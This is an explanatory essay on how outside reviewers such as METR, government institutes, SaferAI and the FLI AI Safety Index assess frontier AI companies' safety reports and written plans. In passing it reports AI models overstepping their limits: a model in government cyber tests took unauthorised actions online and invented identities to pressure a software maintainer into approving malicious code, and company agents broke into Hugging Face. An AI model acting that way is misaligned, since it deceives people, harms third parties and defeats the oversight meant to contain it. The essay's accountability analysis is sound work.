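Although METR agreed, its confidence in both reviews depended partly on what happened after the model went on sale, so neither review could have justified the decision to release it. A reviewer should give separate verdicts on the company's conclusion and on its argument. When a review is meant to inform a release, the verdict on the argument matters more, because a company that reaches the right answer through a bad argument may well use the same argument for its next, more capable model.

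Anthropic's case relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that it had not published. In its May review, METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave them out.

### A short review in October and a long one in November

METR next reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it entirely. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known about it.

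The other review was part of a much deeper investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

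METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to them, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

The main measurement used an index that combined many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

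The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates how uncertain the figure is. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

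Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not carry over to messier work.

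METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on how fast the company would expect to progress without AI, so a doubling in speed doesn't by itself prove that the company has crossed it.

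Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work: in informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up model improvement by the same factor.

### What the August report left out

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared with the assessment on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

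METR had read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". However, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

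This is the strongest evidence so far that outside review is worth the effort. Even a careful reader of the public report could not have found the difference, which concerned a threshold that Anthropic itself had chosen as a warning. But the evidence came late. By 5 November, 83 days had passed since Anthropic published the report, and nearly four months since the date of the models it described.

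The public couldn't check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

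Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. A company that says it needs to stay at the frontier to do safety research should want someone to verify that split.

The table compares the terms of the five reviews.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | What stayed private, or could have |
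|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, staff | Some technical details; Anthropic's answers to the checklist |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report; answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of Anthropic's report |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some internal evidence | Internal tests, monitoring and survey data |
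| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report | Nothing from the review, though Anthropic could have blocked it |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report, and the pace of progress | Eleven weeks of internal data; about fifteen interviews | Most of the key evidence |

Deeper access came with heavier redactions. This is partly unavoidable, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more that it can't repeat. So if Larkspur advertises how much its reviewer saw, it should also disclose how much of that the reviewer could publish.

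Some reviews still let the company influence the wording. METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could speed up AI research in a summary published on 9 November, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for the system card. METR took no payment for this work and disclosed the arrangement at the top of the page. Readers need at least that disclosure to judge the summary.

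### Four companies in one pilot

A review of one company can't show whether others are any better. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. It assessed each company as a whole, independently of any particular model's release. METR intends to repeat the exercise, which suits risks that can arise before a model is released.

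Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the compromises this involved. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made small corrections in response. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without any public announcement. The report names four participants, and readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

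Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, three would get bad results, and two of those three leave. The public report then covers eight companies, one with bad results, so the share of bad results falls from 30% to about 13% even though nobody lied.

METR mentioned a company's redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that weren't solidly defensible or particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer standards on disclosure next time. A reader commented on the published summary that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

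Letting companies leave silently was probably worth accepting for a first attempt, since they might not have joined otherwise, but it shouldn't become a permanent term. Larkspur could agree in advance that if it leaves a review, the reviewer may publish the date it left.

### Government testers

Governments can test models without depending on the industry for money, and their staff can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which wrote the risk framework that Oakmere used. Both began by testing companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a company could refuse them access.

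In 2024 the British institute said it would publish only part of what it finds, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating its tests. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and it can't hold back a release. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress towards a jailbreak.

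The institute has reported an incident that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic, which is a fairly good sign that neither can easily suppress a result. The incident, reported on 4 August 2026, happened during the institute's own cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5, which was running without cyber safeguards. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. Bot Mutiny describes how the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

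CAISI's position is harder to judge. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the full terms, so it left unclear which findings a company could stop the institute from publishing. Later that year, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

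In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed and critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anybody can download the weights. CAISI may therefore find it easiest to criticise the models of foreign competitors. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. That duty is awkward to combine with reporting on the same technology's faults.

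Before the work starts, Larkspur should ask a government tester in writing which results the tester may publish without Larkspur's consent, and whether Larkspur may describe results the tester doesn't publish. Otherwise the public may hear only that the government "tested" the model, which is compatible with almost any result.

### Who picks the reviewer?

The most obvious worry is that the company chooses its own reviewer. Suppose Larkspur informally consults five honest and competent reviewers, whose private estimates of the yearly risk are 1 in 300,000, 1 in 150,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 20,000. Larkspur hires the first, who sincerely reports that estimate, and the public reads about a risk only a third of the middle estimate.

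In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic says that evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a team of six with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and notes that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

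This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. It also cites Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, as arguing that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Redactions that remove a test's data would prevent outsiders from repeating it.

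METR has reasonable protection against financial pressure. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. METR could survive financially without Anthropic's cooperation, but it couldn't do this kind of review without access. It acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

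METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. It rejected one of Anthropic's arguments in May, and in November it contradicted the public version of a report on a matter the company cared about. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who also writes as thezvi, notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Reviewers trying to please the company or confirm their own beliefs would probably have written something milder.

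In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. This protection doesn't rely on any one reviewer's good record. It also makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for a company to get away with using a friendly one. Cotra also thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence than by checking existing claims.

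Six weeks after she wrote this, METR published an assessment with most of its best evidence redacted. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that this would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended the redactions because the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals move faster. The second reason deserves some weight, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research could help competitors do the same, and a faster race would leave less time for safety work. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and Anthropic alone decided where to make them.

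Someone other than the company's chosen reviewer could read the full version without it being made public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, which would draw less attention, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not requested one for that month's report.

Larkspur could arrange a second reading itself. It could publish a list of five qualified reviewers and have its board draw one by lot for each report, which would remove the advantage Larkspur gained from learning reviewers' views before choosing one. A second reviewer from the list would read everything Larkspur had redacted and publish one page stating whether the redacted evidence supports the first reviewer's conclusion and which redactions the second reviewer would have refused.

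## Grading the written plans

Few people will ever see a company's unredacted evidence, but anyone can read its plan, and several groups now grade these plans in public. The grade can depend as much on the grading method as on the plan. Graders can ask a few broad questions, score the text against a long list of criteria with fixed weights, or give a panel of experts a file on everything the company does.

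### Seven broad criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, was an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. The paper does not include grades for any company, but the rubric is easy to try on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Criterion | What a grader asks | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
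|---|---|---|
| Credibility | If the company followed the plan, would the risk stay acceptable? | Concrete descriptions of dangerous abilities, but no figure for the risk that may remain |
| Robustness | Would the plan still work if something went wrong or the risks changed? | Several layers of safeguards, but no fixed schedule for retesting |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Probably, since OpenAI did hold back its largest training run in August 2026 |
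| Compliance | Will staff follow the plan? | A board committee can review decisions, but there is no internal audit |
| Empowerment | Do the people who carry it out have enough resources and authority? | The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the leadership can decide without it |
| Transparency | Can outsiders tell what the company promises, and why? | Detailed examples of safeguards for High models, none for Critical ones |
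| External scrutiny | Do outsiders check the plan and whether the company follows it? | Outside tests of some safeguards, but no audit of compliance |

The rubric grades whether a plan is good separately from whether a company will follow it. For example, a promise to train every model in a sealed bunker with no network connection might be very credible but not at all feasible.

When a rubric's criteria are broad, two sensible people could give OpenAI a B and a D for robustness and have no way to settle the disagreement. Stelling and colleagues criticize broad criteria in general because such criteria don't specify what a company would have to do to meet them.

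### Sixty-five narrow ones

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, first released its ratings of companies' plans in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It scored each plan on 65 criteria, from 0% if the plan didn't mention the criterion to 100% if the plan was exemplary. The raters read only the plans, not system cards or research papers. A company gets less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". SaferAI published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them.

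Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each scored 16%, Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores look dreadful partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. (The study's opening summary gives 51%, because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis than the detailed results do.)

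| Dimension, each a quarter of the total | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks, mostly with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance scores fastest, because they can copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. Risk analysis scores would be harder to raise, since even the best existing practices combined reach only 39%, and companies would have to invent some of the methods they need.

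SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust G42's rank, but excluding G42's scores would lower the 54% figure by only about 1.5 points.

### One promise, from criterion to total

In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic still promised to pause if safeguards weren't ready. SaferAI gave the policy half marks on that criterion, partly because its wording was weaker on deployment than on training. The table shows how that 50% affects the final score.

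| Level | What goes into it | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The promise to halt | 50% |
| Group: putting the risk tolerance into practice | Risk indicators 33% (weight 30%), control indicators 24% (30%), proof that the two match 10% (20%), promise to halt 50% (20%) | 29% |
| Dimension: analysing and evaluating risks | Setting a tolerance 7% (weight 35%), the group above 29% (65%) | 21% |
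| Total | The four dimensions, 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, weighted equally | 34% |

If Anthropic had deleted the promise and changed nothing else, its score would have fallen to 19% for the group, 15% for the dimension and about 33% in total, roughly level with OpenAI. Under these weights, the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 accounted for about 1.6 points out of 100.

Fixed weights don't account for how some promises depend on others. A company that will never pause still earns points for its thresholds and tests, even though they lose much of their purpose if it won't stop. But the weights are public, so anyone who thinks pausing should count for ten times as much can recalculate the scores.

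### The weakest areas

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and the other three scored 10% or less. The 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI dropped this effort from the 2025 edition.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. The three criteria for defining a tolerance are worth 7 points of the total, and Meta scored highest on them with about 2. Larkspur's one-sentence risk tolerance would earn most of the 7. Few improvements to a plan take so little writing, although a company may fear being held to the number.

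Independent oversight was also rare. Only Anthropic clearly had an executive risk officer, and SaferAI couldn't tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. METR will publish its own risk assessments under an October 2026 arrangement with Anthropic, which partly addresses the lack of such a promise.

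Plans for keeping control of a misaligned model scored even lower, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do, which may honestly reflect the state of the science but gives readers no commitments to hold them to.

### Promises that got weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, which let the researchers compare the old and new texts. xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside red-teaming of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing of safeguards is gone.

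xAI's timing was worse than its wording. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyber ability, and the final version of the framework left those thresholds out.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave AI doubling the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. The September edition gave no figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who reviews a model.

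A company may weaken its written plan while its practice stays the same or improves. But neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether this had happened. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise, for which the company gave detailed public reasons that readers could at least dispute.

All of these scores apply to the plans as they stood in 2025. SaferAI gave 34% to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy completely, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Google DeepMind has also issued a newer edition of its plan. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is still in force, although the company promised in August 2026 to rewrite it.

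### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than the written plans. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent all nine a survey, and five answered.

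Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
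|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
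| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and one passage of the index gives it a C+ anyway.

The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the letter grades. They found that no company had run a trial with human volunteers, like the one Larkspur plans, on the main model under review. They also noticed that OpenAI completed its outside testing only after broad internal use. They want OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and they want Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

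Reviewers considered that withdrawn promise much more serious than SaferAI's weights would imply. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade in the industry.

### Where the two rankings disagree

Only five companies appear in both.

| Company | SaferAI, total | Index, safety frameworks | Index, overall |
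|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model could cause harm and how the company would monitor it after release. Google DeepMind's framework used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts published research, outside testing and the treatment of whistleblowers, where Google DeepMind does better than Meta.

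That doesn't explain why the order also changes in the frameworks column, where both groups judged much the same kind of document. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, but its reviewers chose their own weights and read later editions of the frameworks. Those differences were enough to overturn a one-point lead. Meta, for example, had added provisions on loss of control that SaferAI hadn't found in the earlier text.

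xAI fell furthest, from the middle of SaferAI's list to a failing grade, largely because of what its products had done. Reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. A company can write a middling plan and still run a terrible product.

The institute relied on SaferAI's work, so the agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. SaferAI left out companies without a framework, such as DeepSeek, and the index left out Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA.

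### Did companies keep their promises?

A few studies grade what companies did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% (52% in the paper's conference version). OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

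Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. A zero could mean that a company had bad security, that it had good security but kept it secret, or that it hardly developed models and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count, and that companies publish it.

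Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because the test is whether a company has published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, a few more than at the original summit, and finds that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one.

Publishing something didn't always satisfy the commitment. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, checked the sixteen original signatories. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, reported that most had missed at least one part of what they promised. Companies can also break the promises in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released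 Grok 4 without a model card, after committing to share its test results.

When graders don't separate promises from conduct, they can reward a company for a promise it didn't keep. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a little credit in the frameworks domain for signing safety commitments. Z.ai should have lost marks for signing the Seoul commitments and never publishing the framework they required.

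### Do graders reward the wrong things?

The most serious complaint is that graders reward disclosure. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company with excellent security would score badly if it disclosed nothing, and a company might score well by publishing good commitments that it then ignored.

Events in 2026 support the complaint. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies at the top of both rankings, had the best-documented safeguard failures of the year. Anthropic's weapons filters were off for its contractors the whole time SaferAI was grading version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and nobody could have learned this from the text. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about five weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence.

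These companies' failures are well documented partly because they publish more, while a company that publishes little can hide a great deal. Disclosure also lets outsiders catch broken promises later, so it deserves some credit, but it isn't evidence that a model is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly recommends that buyers use the index to compare suppliers' governance rather than their products. Oakmere, for instance, could not tell from Anthropic's C+ whether a claims tool built on the lab's model treats translated documents fairly.

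SaferAI also concedes that it checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. Suppose Larkspur requires full safeguards once 25% of novices can finish its test task, and a rival waits until 90% can. Both companies have a clear numerical threshold, so both could get full marks for it. Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. These details are useful, but a thief may get in through something they don't mention. Judging quality would require the kind of inside access METR has had, and no outside group has that at twelve companies.

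Graders also bring their own view of the risk. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the institute. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the grade, and someone who thinks human extinction from AI is far-fetched would probably give it less weight.

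The reviewers' fears lower the grades somewhat but don't change which company leads. Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+, but the top four would stay in the same order and no company would get better than a B-.

SaferAI's criteria also reflect a point of view. Several of its staff helped design the scheme behind them, so a company that manages risk differently will lose marks. Cohere came last, with 8%, partly because it deliberately leaves out nuclear weapons and self-copying models, arguing that the research on those dangers is still immature. That position is defensible for a company whose models are far from the frontier, and a reader who agrees with it would have reason to give Cohere a higher score.

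Rankings are most useful for finding large gaps. Anthropic's plan contains much more than Cohere's, but the one-point difference between Meta and Google DeepMind is almost meaningless.

### A checklist for reading a plan

Anyone can roughly grade a plan in an hour or two by reading it alongside its previous edition.

- **Edition.** Check the date and look for a list of changes with reasons. If there isn't one, compare the sections on thresholds and stopping first.
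- **Verbs.** Search for "may", "appropriate" and "as needed". Cross out every sentence that depends on one of them and see what is left.
- **Triggers.** Pick one threshold and try to name a test result that would cross it. Then find out what the company does if it can't rule out that the model has crossed.
- **Remaining risk.** Look for a probability and a severity. If there are only adjectives, the company can decide what they mean on the day of the release.
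- **Internal use.** See whether the rules apply before staff and the company's own agents start using the model.
- **Competitors.** Find any clause that lets the company relax its safeguards because of a rival, and check whether it covers protection against the company's own models.
- **Refusal.** Name the person who can block a release, then find out who can dismiss that person.
- **Outsiders.** Check who reviews the company's claims, who chooses them, and whether the company can stop them from publishing.
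- **Conduct.** Choose one promise with a date or a number in it, and find out whether the company kept it.
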